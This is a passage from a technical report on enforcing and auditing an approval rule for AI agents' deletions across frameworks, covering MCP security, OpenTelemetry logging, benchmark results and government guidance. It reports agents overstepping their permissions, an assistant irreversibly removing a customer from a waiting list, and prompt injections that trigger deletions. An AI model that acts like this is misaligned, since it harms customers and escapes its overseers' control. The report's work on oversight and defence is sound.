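An optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization may be the most important addition for large organisations. Carleton (2026), one of MCP's core maintainers, announced in June in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. Instead of each employee authorising each server separately, the security team sets the policy once in the company's identity provider, the service that already handles employees' logins.

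According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude uses the extension, the identity provider issues a signed statement of who the user is. Claude presents it to the MCP server's authorization server, which returns an access token without the user seeing a consent screen. The company can therefore decide in one place which employees' agents can reach the customer database, whichever framework they use, as long as the framework's client supports the extension. The extension does not provide approval for individual deletions, and skipping the consent screen removes a moment when an employee might have questioned the connection.

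The maintainers also promised to keep deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months, or ninety days in an expedited case. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest date that features deprecated in this revision could be removed. These features include sampling, where a server asks the client's model to generate text; roots, where a client tells a server which files it should work with; and the protocol's own logging feature.

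### Which complaints the revision meets

| NSA complaint | Position since July 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ties a session to an identity | There are no sessions, and an authorised HTTP client sends a token with every request | Authorization is optional |
| Client and server cannot exchange roles | Clearer rules on requesting additional scopes | Each server defines its own scopes |
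| Approvals are weak, and trusted servers can change unnoticed | No new requirement | Consent and notice of changed tools are recommendations |
| The specification sets no rules for the life of a token | Some clients' refresh tokens must change regularly | Short-lived access tokens are a recommendation |
| Repeated messages can repeat an action | Clients must resend a request if its response stream breaks | Tool developers have to prevent duplicates |
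| Implementations behave differently | New standard features need a conformance test | Versions and optional features still differ |

The revision addresses the first complaint most fully. It also addresses the NSA's broader objection that MCP let servers make requests of clients, which reverses the usual arrangement. Servers can now request input only while handling a client's call, so a user should never receive a prompt unless their client has made a call.

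The complaint about tokens was too broad for the current specification. The security rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) require authorization servers to replace the refresh tokens that public clients use to get new access tokens. Public clients are programs, such as desktop applications, that cannot keep a secret safely. The rules also forbid a server from passing a client's token to another service. But the specification does not cover the workings of the authorization server, so a company has to check for itself how quickly it can cut off a stolen token.

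The protocol's handling of approval has changed least. A server should notify subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but a malicious server can stay silent, and the host doesn't have to ask the user for approval again. This was one of the NSA's most practical concerns, and companies still have to deal with it in the host or at a gateway.

The new rule on lost connections makes duplicate requests a more pressing problem. Earlier versions let a client resume a broken response stream. Now the client must resend the request with a new ID, although the server may already have carried out the first one. A second attempt to delete customer 4471 does little harm, but a second refund costs money. The idempotent label marks tools that are safe to repeat, though, like the other labels, it may be false. The tool's developer can provide better protection by giving each refund a unique identifier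 and refusing to process the same one twice. An auditor should also expect to find two requests in the log for one approval.

### Duties that moved to developers

SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. The removal of sessions is the clearest example. A server that needs to connect several calls now returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it in later calls. The server should check on every call that the caller is entitled to use that basket. If the server has no authentication, anyone who obtains the identifier can use it, so the developer should make the identifier hard to guess and set it to expire.

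Servers also need to check confirmations. When a server responds to a deletion request by asking for confirmation, it can attach a note of what it was doing, which the client sends back with the answer. Because the note passes through the client, someone could alter it. If the server doesn't check the note, an approval for one customer might be used for another. The TypeScript guide tells developers to sign the note and tie the signature to the user, the original call and an expiry time. The kit includes a helper for this, but developers have to switch it on.

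Roots, the feature that lets clients tell a server which directories to work in, is being phased out. Developers should instead pass the locations as tool arguments or put them in the server's configuration. A company that relied on roots therefore has to set the same limit separately for each server.

Akamai says the revision eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that poorly secured application state could expose customer data. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* argues that agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation and audit all remain outside the specification. Both companies sell security products and benefit from emphasizing gaps. Tigera also slightly overstates its point about individual requests, because a server can now require particular scopes for a particular call. The point still holds for the deletion rule, because the protocol doesn't define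 what counts as a manager's approval.

### One protocol, several behaviours

MCP has had five versions, and they offer different controls. According to *Protocol Versions*, a page in the Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK documentation, the first version had neither OAuth authorization nor tool annotations. The March 2025 version added both, and the June 2025 version let servers ask the user questions.

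The July 2026 version also breaks compatibility. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) separates modern software, which uses the new version, from legacy software, which still relies on the handshake. A client and server cannot work together if one supports only the modern version and the other only legacy versions. Software that supports both can connect to either, but it follows the older rules when the other side is legacy. When the revision came out, most large organisations were on the November 2025 version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic was introducing support for the revision across its Claude products in stages.

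Even the official kits default to different protocol versions. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains that a client built with the Python kit tries the new version first and falls back if the server is too old. According to the TypeScript kit's beta documentation, its clients use the older protocol until the developer opts in to the new one. Two teams with up-to-date software could therefore connect to the same server using different versions.

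A security team can't tell from the protocol version which checks are running. In the TypeScript kit, developers enable the new authorization checks separately from the protocol version, so a client can use the July 2026 version without the full issuer check, or the older version with it. Extensions add further variation because both sides must support them. If one side doesn't, the other must return to the core protocol or refuse the request. A company that has adopted Enterprise-Managed Authorization may therefore still have some agents whose users authorise each server one by one.

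Suppose three of the company's agents use MCP and the same customer server code. The company still has to enforce the deletion rule differently for each. The first agent has a Python client and connects over HTTP with the new version, so the gateway can recognise the deletion tool from the header. The second has a TypeScript client on the older version. The specification advises gateways not to trust such headers from older clients, so the gateway has to read the message body or reject the call. The third starts its own copy of the server on an employee's laptop and communicates with it over stdio. Its calls never pass through the HTTP gateway, and its credentials come from the laptop.

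Better testing will reduce some of these differences. Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate says that a proposed standard feature cannot become final until the project's conformance tests cover it. The official Ruby kit passes all of those tests for the two versions they score. This is evidence that the kit handles messages correctly, but not that an application built with it asks for approval before deleting a customer record.

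A company that writes its own customer server can avoid part of the problem by handling approval in that server. Since November 2025, MCP has allowed a server to respond to a call by sending the user to a web page. In the current version, the client then repeats the call to get the outcome. If the page requires a manager to sign in, the server can record who approved the deletion of customer 4471 without relying on the host, and the same code works with every framework whose client supports these requests. If a framework's client doesn't support them, the server can refuse to delete anything. The company can't add such a page to a server that a supplier runs, so it still needs a gateway or the frameworks' own hooks for those servers.

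## Whether logs from different frameworks can be compared

When a company's own server requires a manager's approval for a deletion, it can also record that approval. For tools on a supplier's server, an auditor has to rely on what each agent framework or gateway recorded. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, can give those records a common format. But its standard fields for AI agents omit who asked for an action, which rule applied and who approved it, so a company has to add these facts itself in every framework.

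### What an overseer needs from a log

An auditor judging the deletion of customer 4471 needs to know who asked for it and which rule the system applied, as well as the agent, the tool call, the approver and the result. The customer may have asked for the deletion, or an instruction hidden in an email may have caused it. Policies also change, so a deletion that would break today's policy may have complied with the one in force in March.

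A company may be legally required to keep such records. It also needs them to check that the systems meant to block unapproved deletions work.

### Traces, spans and standard fields

OpenTelemetry records an agent run as a trace made up of spans, each of which records one step. A span contains a start time, an end time, a status, a set of named fields and the ID of the span that started it. If a customer's request leads the model to call the deletion tool, the trace contains a span for the agent run, with spans for the model call and the tool call beneath it.

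An auditor can compare spans from two frameworks only if both use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions provide those names. Under *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span for an agent run can carry the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for model calls, such as the provider and the model, and for tool calls, such as the tool's name and the call's identifier.

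For MCP traffic, OpenTelemetry has fields for the method, the protocol version, the address of a resource and the session. The version field is useful because different versions of MCP offer different controls. The session field is going out of date because calls under the July 2026 version have no protocol session.

A call to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server involves two programs, and each may keep its own records. An MCP proposal documents how a client can put a trace identifier inside the tool call so the server's records can join the same trace. Without this identifier, an auditor may have to match the two records of one deletion by time and arguments. Even inside the agent's application, one deletion can produce both a general tool span and an MCP span, so the auditor has to decide which kind to count.

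The standard fields cover the overseer's needs unevenly:

| What the overseer needs | Standard field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | None on the agent-run or tool span | No |
| Which agent acted | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.version` on the agent-run span | Yes, when available |
| Which tool ran | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| With which arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No, developers must opt in |
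| Which rule applied | None | No |
| Who approved | None | No |
| What resulted | `error.type` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Errors yes, results only if developers opt in |

By default, a log can show that the support agent used the deletion tool at 10:02 but not which customer it deleted, because the tool's arguments and results may contain sensitive information.

Developers using OpenTelemetry can leave the model's instructions, inputs and outputs out of the spans (the default), record them in the spans, or store them elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large or sensitive content, partly because a company can then restrict access to that content. But its documentation lists a common format for the references as still to do, so an auditor may have to follow a different kind of reference for each framework.

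Refused calls are harder to compare. The conventions define the tool span as a record of a tool's execution, and a call that a manager refuses never executes, so one framework might record the refusal as an error and another might record nothing. Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to measure response times, but the deletion rule requires a record of every attempt, so a company would have to exempt traces of those attempts from sampling.

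### Private fields for rules and approvals

Some developers have defined their own spans to fill the gap. Microsoft defines a span for each guardrail evaluation, which should be nested under the span for the model or tool call that the guardrail protects. NVIDIA's guardrail software uses one span for each rule and another for each action the rule runs. ai-tool-guard, a library that checks tool calls, emits a span after every policy evaluation with the verdict, the reason and the matching rules, and a separate span for the wait for approval.

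All of these logs can go into one OpenTelemetry database, but a search for blocked deletions has to use different names for each product. The spans are also produced at different times. One of NVIDIA's two guardrail engines reconstructs its spans after the request finishes, while ai-tool-guard emits its verdict before acting on it. A monitor that must raise an alarm before a deletion could therefore use ai-tool-guard's span but not that NVIDIA engine's.

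### A standard still in development

The shared names may also change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP to their own repository in June 2026 so they could develop on a separate schedule. The conventions for generative AI still had the status "Development", and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August.

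Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added the MCP conventions.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep its default output unchanged and offer a setting that switches to the latest version. This keeps existing dashboards working, but two frameworks can both follow the guidance and still use different names for the same field. Version 1.36 also predates the fields for tool-call details, so a framework that stays on it may put the deleted customer's number in a field of its own or leave it out.

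### MCP's own logging feature

MCP servers can send structured log messages to clients, but Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) deprecates this feature from 28 July 2026. It recommends that developers switch to OpenTelemetry or, for servers that run as local programs, the standard error stream, a channel for diagnostic text. According to the proposal behind the change, these tools are mature and widely used, and a second logging channel inside the protocol adds little value for its complexity.

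Existing code still works. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* describes the change as advisory, and the Python kit only shows a warning. But under the new version, a client has to set a log level in each request. According to the PHP kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, a client gets no log messages for a request that doesn't set one. A team that upgrades without adding this setting could lose its servers' log messages without noticing.

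Losing the feature matters little to an auditor, because its messages contain whatever the server's developer chose to send. The PHP kit also forwards only the text of each message, without any structured details attached to it. OpenTelemetry is better for audit records, but someone has to add it to each server.

The NSA found in its guidance that many MCP implementations log little or nothing, though it did not measure how common this is. A shared log format doesn't help when there are few or no records to convert. A company that depends on a server like this has to record the calls in its own frameworks or at a gateway.

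### Converting records from five frameworks

In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) convert records from five frameworks into one schema. The frameworks are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Agents SDK, Google's ADK, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A tool-call record contains the tool's name, arguments and result. A communication record contains the sender, the recipient and the message. Both types of record also contain a time, a sequence number, the agent's identifier and role, and details of the original source.

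Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw save their sessions as files in different formats. For each, the researchers wrote an importer that reads the files after the run and pairs every tool call with its result in a common record. The Codex importer also uses the agent's working folder to identify which agent produced each file. The OpenAI SDK and ADK run inside the researchers' own program, so the researchers wrapped each tool in code that writes the common record as soon as the call happens.

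The importers remove the prefixes that MCP adds to tool names, so that a tool has the same name in every framework's log. This could also merge tools from different servers if the tools have the same name. The schema also keeps the raw name, so an auditor can separate them.

Liu and colleagues used the common log to test whether agents stayed within their permissions. In each of their 210 tasks, a team of agents gets an ordinary request, such as processing a refund, along with tools and records that some of the agents should not use. The tasks cover eight fields, including finance and healthcare. After each run, a program checks the log against rules that the agents never saw.

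The program scores three kinds of boundary: the use of ordinary tools, the use of tools that handle protected resources such as customer records, and the flow of information between agents. Each score starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for a minor violation and 0.30 for a serious one, down to a minimum of 0. Four serious violations are therefore enough to reach zero. The average of the three scores, S, then multiplies a measure of performance:

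Overall score = S × (0.7C + 0.15A + 0.15P)

C is task completion, A is the validity of individual actions, and P is stability when the researchers add prompt injections, ambiguous goals or tool errors. An agent that completes every task but scores zero on every boundary gets an overall score of zero.

The study tested ten combinations of model and framework. Three models ran both in OpenClaw and in their developer's own framework, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw had the best overall score:

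| Model | Framework | Boundaries (S) | Completion (C) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

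The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its results table has 0.41 for Gemini, which also fits the formula.

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed the most work but broke many boundaries, while Gemini completed much less and broke far fewer. Ranking them by finished tasks alone would have put them in the wrong order for safety. All ten combinations had a serious weakness to prompt injection, with stability scores between 0.17 and 0.24. Teams of agents also did worse than single agents, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.91 for ordinary tools and 0.63 compared with 0.85 for protected resources.

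All ten combinations scored lowest on protected resources. This score counts calls to resource-handling tools that the agent's role should not use or does not need. Resource-handling tools account for about 38 of the 55 permission entries in an average task, so agents had more opportunities to lose points there. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents tend to choose a reasonable tool and apply it to the wrong record. That would be important for the deletion rule, but the protected-resources score doesn't measure such errors. A call with the right tool and the wrong customer number affects A, the score for valid actions.

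The scoring also affects the comparison between frameworks because it counts violations without adjusting for the number of actions. GPT-5.4 took substantially more actions in Codex than in OpenClaw, so its lower boundary score in Codex may partly reflect longer runs. The additional violations are still a risk for a company, which cares about the total number of wrongful deletions, but they aren't evidence that each action was more dangerous. The researchers ran each task once by default, and GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judged the actions and contributed to the completion scores, so the large differences are more believable than the small ones.

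The conversion could also distort the results. Each recorded violation lowers the score, so a call missing from the log can raise it. The software flags a run with no tool calls and no final answer, but that check would not catch an importer that missed one call in ten. Liu and colleagues argue that their comparison measures differences in safety, not in data capture, because all five frameworks feed the same schema, but a shared schema is not enough to establish this. A better check would be to record the same run both from session files and through wrapped tools, and compare the two logs.

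The study gives overseers good evidence that a common log of tool calls is practical, with separate code for each framework. It is weaker evidence about logging approvals, because the schema has an event for access decisions but the fields the paper lists don't include the person who approved a call. Such a field would have been of little use in the benchmark, which tests what agents do on their own.

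### Recording in a common format from the start

*An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents A2E, which attaches a monitor to each framework and produces OpenTelemetry-compatible spans during the run instead of importing session files. An adapter detects each event in the framework, such as a tool call. The event is then classified, using a shared vocabulary, as an agent, a chain of steps, a model call, a tool or a skill. The monitor records when it began and ended, whether it succeeded and which step started it.

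A2E has adapters for 23 benchmarks and nine frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and ADK. Because the adapters use a shared interface, as with MCP, A2E needs only 32 of them instead of a separate integration for each of the 207 framework-benchmark pairs. Somebody still has to update an adapter when its framework changes. Microsoft's AutoGen also needed an isolated environment because its software dependencies conflicted with the rest.

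Average correctness across the benchmarks ranged from about 0.42 in the worst framework to 0.77 in the best, with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in each. Wang and colleagues call this difference limited, which seems wrong for a gap of 35 percentage points. Their more useful finding is that planning, tool use and efficiency varied even more. Two frameworks can reach similar answers by different routes, and the difference is visible only in the trace.

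A2E records more of a run, including model calls, delays and errors, than the schema in Liu and colleagues' study does. But it is meant to evaluate agents' capabilities, and its five categories of behaviour don't include permission checks or approvals. An organisation could add them, but each of the nine adapters would then need an equivalent event in its framework to record, and some frameworks may not have one.

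### A common format without a common meaning

An adapter that converts logs to a common format can put every record into the right columns and still misrepresent what happened. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes structural uniformity, where records have the same fields, from semantic equivalence, where those fields mean the same thing. It finds that existing methods are better at achieving structural uniformity than semantic equivalence, because each mapping depends on the conventions of its source. The survey bases this conclusion on a comparison of how the methods work, and did not measure how often a conversion changes a record's meaning.

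The survey also finds that logs usually contain inputs, results and timings, but less often the permissions behind an action. Software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to deliberately link the permission to it. One exception is a shared gateway that records the delegation and authorization behind each action. If the original log lacks this information, later processing can only infer it, and auditors cannot use an inferred approval.

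Converting logs can lose an approval that both frameworks recorded. In an invented example, a company runs the same deletion through two frameworks as a trial, and Ana Costa, a manager, approves it both times.

| Fact | Framework A | Framework B | Common log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | delete_customer | crm.delete_customer | delete_customer |
| Customer | 4471 | 4471 | 4471 |
| Approval | A separate span with Costa's name and the answer "yes" | A field on the tool call, "approved: true" | Nothing |
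| Result | Success | Success | Success |

The common log has fields for the tool, its arguments and its result, as in Liu and colleagues' tool-call record. It has no record type or field for approvals, so framework A's adapter drops the approval span and framework B's adapter drops the approval field. Without a record of approval, both deletions look like breaches of the rule.

Adding an "approved" field to the common log could make matters worse. Framework B might write "approved: true" both when a manager approves a call and when a standing rule lets it through without review. An auditor could then mistake an automatic permission for a manager's decision. Auditors would ask about a missing approval, but they probably wouldn't question a false one.

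The common log needs separate fields for the decision, whether a person or a rule made it, and the person's identity or the rule's version. For framework B, the company's application has to supply Costa's name, because the framework stores only "true". OpenTelemetry lets developers add such fields, but until it standardises them, each company has to choose its own names and meanings for them.

The company can test its adapters before relying on them. In each framework, it could run one deletion that a manager approves, one that a rule allows, one that a manager refuses and one that fails, then check whether someone reading only the common log can tell them apart. It should also keep the original records so that, if an adapter dropped the approvals, it can correct the adapter and convert the old logs again.

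## What governments and industry bodies ask of agent controls

Several governments and industry bodies published guidance on agents in 2026. Most of their demands name no framework, so a company can apply them to both CrewAI and LangGraph. The guidance is expert judgement, supported by scenarios and experience rather than by measurements of how much each control reduces harm. Some demands are much easier to check than others. An auditor can quickly find out whether each agent has its own credentials, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a company monitors its agents' reasoning well enough.

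### The Five Eyes guidance

The broadest document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. One of the five, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The law firm Mayer Brown counts more than 100 recommendations in its summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). They have no legal force, though the firm expects that they may influence regulators.

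The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

| Risk | What it covers | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Insecure setup, such as checking permissions only at start-up | A support agent keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker compromises one of its components |
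| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An update agent deletes firewall logs at the request of a user outside the privileged IT group |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept another agent's false output as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace why an action happened | A payment goes wrong after several agents each made part of the decision |

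In the procurement scenario, the attacker acts through a trusted agent, so the audit log looks legitimate. A log that records the agent but not the person behind the request would not reveal the attack.

On privilege, the agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity in a registry, and they want systems to refuse any agent that isn't listed. Agents should get temporary credentials for high-impact actions and should never be able to change their own privileges. A central service should check identity and authorization on every request. Like a gateway, this service could apply a single policy, but only to the calls that reach it.

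The recommendations on approval come very close to the deletion rule. The agencies list deleting critical records among the actions that need a human checkpoint, and they want approval before any high-impact action runs. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should also wait for a person's approval. But the agencies don't say what the record of an approval should contain.

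A case from August shows the limits of relying on users to approve an agent's actions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. Asking its user for confirmation might have stopped the assistant, but the gym could not control whether someone else's agent asked. The gym needed a check in its own booking system to protect its other customers reliably.

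The agencies ask for monitoring of everything an agent does, including its tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. They say several independent systems should compare the agent's reports with the system logs, and agents should not be able to write to those logs. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

For accountability, the agencies recommend logging by default and keeping a unified audit log of exchanges between agents. They acknowledge that full logs can be so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. They don't specify a log format.

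A company can state nearly all of these demands without naming a framework. An auditor could check some of them as follows:

| Demand | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Every agent is in a registry | Compare the registry with the agents that are running |
| The system checks permission at every request | Withdraw a permission during a run and see whether the next call fails |
| A person approves high-impact actions first | Have the agent try to delete a test record without approval |
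| Agents cannot alter logs | Try to change a log from the agent's environment |
| Monitoring covers internal reasoning | No agreed measure |
| Agents stop and escalate when uncertain | No agreed threshold for uncertainty |

The agencies recommend the registry comparison. The next three checks are simple enough for most companies to run, but a company would have to repeat them in each framework.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out a support agent that can delete customer records, and it is hard to reconcile with their detailed advice on high-stakes actions. The agencies probably expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend. They also say current evaluation methods are so limited that reliably validating agent security is "nearly impossible", which is a good reason to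 treat their own recommendations as informed opinion.

### NIST's standards initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more specific technical guidance. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, sets out three pillars:

1. Support for industry-led agent standards and US leadership in international standards bodies.
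2. Support for open-source protocols that the community develops and maintains.
3. Research on agent security and identity.

NIST warned that innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption", mainly out of concern that agents may not work with other systems. Solving that problem would not automatically make safety controls portable.

The work on identity is closer to what an overseer needs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to test existing identity standards on agents. The project would cover how to identify agents, authorise them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions and track the data they use. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.

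The paper is a draft for public comment. Booth and colleagues ask questions that matter to auditors, including how agents can keep tamper-proof logs and how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it. The project would start with agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so at first it would not help a business like the gym.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, gives some provisional answers based on the public comments. It argues that agent deployments are repeating old mistakes, such as shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access. People also run agents under their own user accounts, so if an agent deletes a customer record, the log may show that an employee did it.

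Two of the standards in the post apply directly to the deletion rule. One is AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, which defines a common way for software to check with an outside service whether an action is allowed. Each framework's hook could send the same query, such as whether this support agent may delete customer 4471, and one service could handle the queries from all of them. The company would still need an adapter for each framework.

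The other standard, Rich Authorization Requests, extends OAuth to allow more detailed permissions. Unlike an ordinary scope, a detailed request could name one customer, if the authorization server and the customer server both support it. The request alone would not show that a manager had approved it.

NIST is more wary of human approval than the Five Eyes agencies are. It compares frequent agent prompts to an attack in which criminals send login requests until a tired user accepts one. Users who get too many prompts learn to click "allow" without reading, so their approvals are weak evidence of what they intended. NIST says there may be no standard for this problem yet. The risk of too many prompts is a reason for the deletion rule to require a manager's approval for deletions but not for ordinary lookups.

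NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens in September. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on agent identity in October. The project's planned practice guide, with example systems built from commercial products, would be more useful for comparing frameworks, but in August NIST still described its publications as plans. That month, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

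In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. One practice is to validate and secure monitoring systems, and another is to collect and keep evidence.

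The practices define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the operator's controls without instruction from the operator or an attacker. This definition covers the support agent deleting a customer unprompted, but not deleting one because of a hidden instruction in an email. An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the log shows where any instruction came from, and OpenTelemetry has no standard field for who gave it.

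### How the Frontier Model Forum divides the duties

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats agent security as a shared responsibility. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief published in June, divides it as follows:

| Party | Its part in agent security |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how others will use their models, defend against prompt injection and poisoned memory, and help others build safeguards |
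| Deployers | Isolate agents, limit their access, monitor them, validate inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, keep audit logs |
| Tool and framework providers | Supply components that developers and deployers can build into their systems |
| Third parties, such as online shops | May be able to detect how much authority an agent has |
| Users | Decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or revoke |

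The entry for tool and framework providers describes their business but gives them no security duty. This is a serious omission, because the same brief calls the framework "a natural control point for monitoring, verification, logging, and enforcement". Only the framework's developer can extend a hook to calls that the hook doesn't already cover. Several of the Forum's members publish agent frameworks, so they have an interest in how security duties are assigned.

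The brief gives stronger guidance on where to put controls. It recommends enforcing fixed limits on tools and actions outside the model's reasoning, with classifiers as an additional defence.

One proposal in the brief is that no agent should combine private data, untrusted content and external communication, known as the "lethal trifecta". This would work well as a common rule. A security team could apply it to any framework by listing what each agent can reach. The list would have to include the command line, which may provide all three. The Forum warns that such limits make agents less useful, and suggests them mainly for higher-risk uses.

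The Forum is less confident than NIST in existing identity standards. It argues that OAuth and similar systems assume predictable software and a single authenticated user or machine. NIST agrees that the standards have to evolve but considers them a sound base. NIST's position is more practical for a company choosing controls now, because short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens already exist and limit the damage even when an agent behaves unpredictably.

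### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

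An agent that decides whether people qualify for public benefits, like the one in Hossain and colleagues' simulated welfare office, would probably count as high-risk, though most customer-support agents probably would not.

The EU AI Act does not name any agent framework. A regulator could easily check whether logs exist and how long a company keeps them. Checking whether they contain enough is harder, because for most systems Article 12 states the purpose of the logs without specifying which fields they must include. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where logs must identify the people who verified each result. A similar requirement for agents would record who approved an action such as deleting a customer's record.

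These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

A technical standard could specify the missing fields before then. International and European standards bodies have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logs, which was still a draft in 2025. If the European Commission formally lists a standard under the Act, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Framework developers would then have a strong reason to produce the same records, though a general standard for AI logs might still omit details specific to tool calls and approvals.

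### Agreement without a common test

In their guidance, the Five Eyes agencies, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum agree on narrow permissions, human approval for consequential actions and enforcement outside the model. They differ more on records. The Five Eyes agencies want comprehensive logs by default, while the Forum recommends audit logs where appropriate and describes records of every action's inputs, rationale and approvals as a possible future practice. EU law will require logs only for some systems.

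None of these documents provides a test of whether a control works the same way in two frameworks. The Five Eyes agencies come closest by advising evaluators to vary an agent's tools, models and access to resources, but they don't mention varying the framework. The Forum says that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks, and the AI Act applies to each high-risk system separately. A company could therefore convince an auditor that two agents both require approval for deletions without anyone checking that the approvals work the same way.

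## Systems that apply one policy across several frameworks

Working systems already apply one policy to agents on many frameworks. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit attaches the policy to each framework's hooks, gateways check calls on their way to the tools, and two research systems, ActPlane and Tether, apply it from the operating system. It is less clear how consistently these systems enforce a policy across frameworks, because none of the evaluations compares the same rule on several of them.

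### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software on 2 April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, its policy engine intercepts an agent's actions before they run and checks them against a company's rules. Developers write the rules in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, or in the policy languages Cedar or Rego. An adapter for each framework passes tool calls to the engine through the framework's own hooks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents.

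*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, Microsoft, 2026) includes an example that comes close to the deletion rule. It requires two approvals, with a 30-minute time limit, for every action whose name starts with "delete_", and applies this to a call that deletes a user's record. The pattern matches a tool named delete_customer, but not the same tool in a framework that lists it as crm.delete_customer, or a general database tool whose query contains a deletion. The toolkit also has a classifier meant to recognise destructive actions however they are worded. It might catch both of these cases, but mosiddi gives no error rate for it. The example sets the number of approvals without specifying who may give them, so the company still has to connect the rule to a system that records who its managers are.

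### An adapter can do no more than its hook

Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft specification, sets out what the toolkit's adapters must do for ten frameworks and model interfaces. If the policy engine crashes, for instance, the adapter must refuse the call. Each session also keeps its own copy of the policy, so nobody can loosen the rules for an agent that is already running, but nobody can tighten them in an emergency either.

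A common contract cannot make the hooks alike. The adapters for five frameworks would treat a deletion quite differently:

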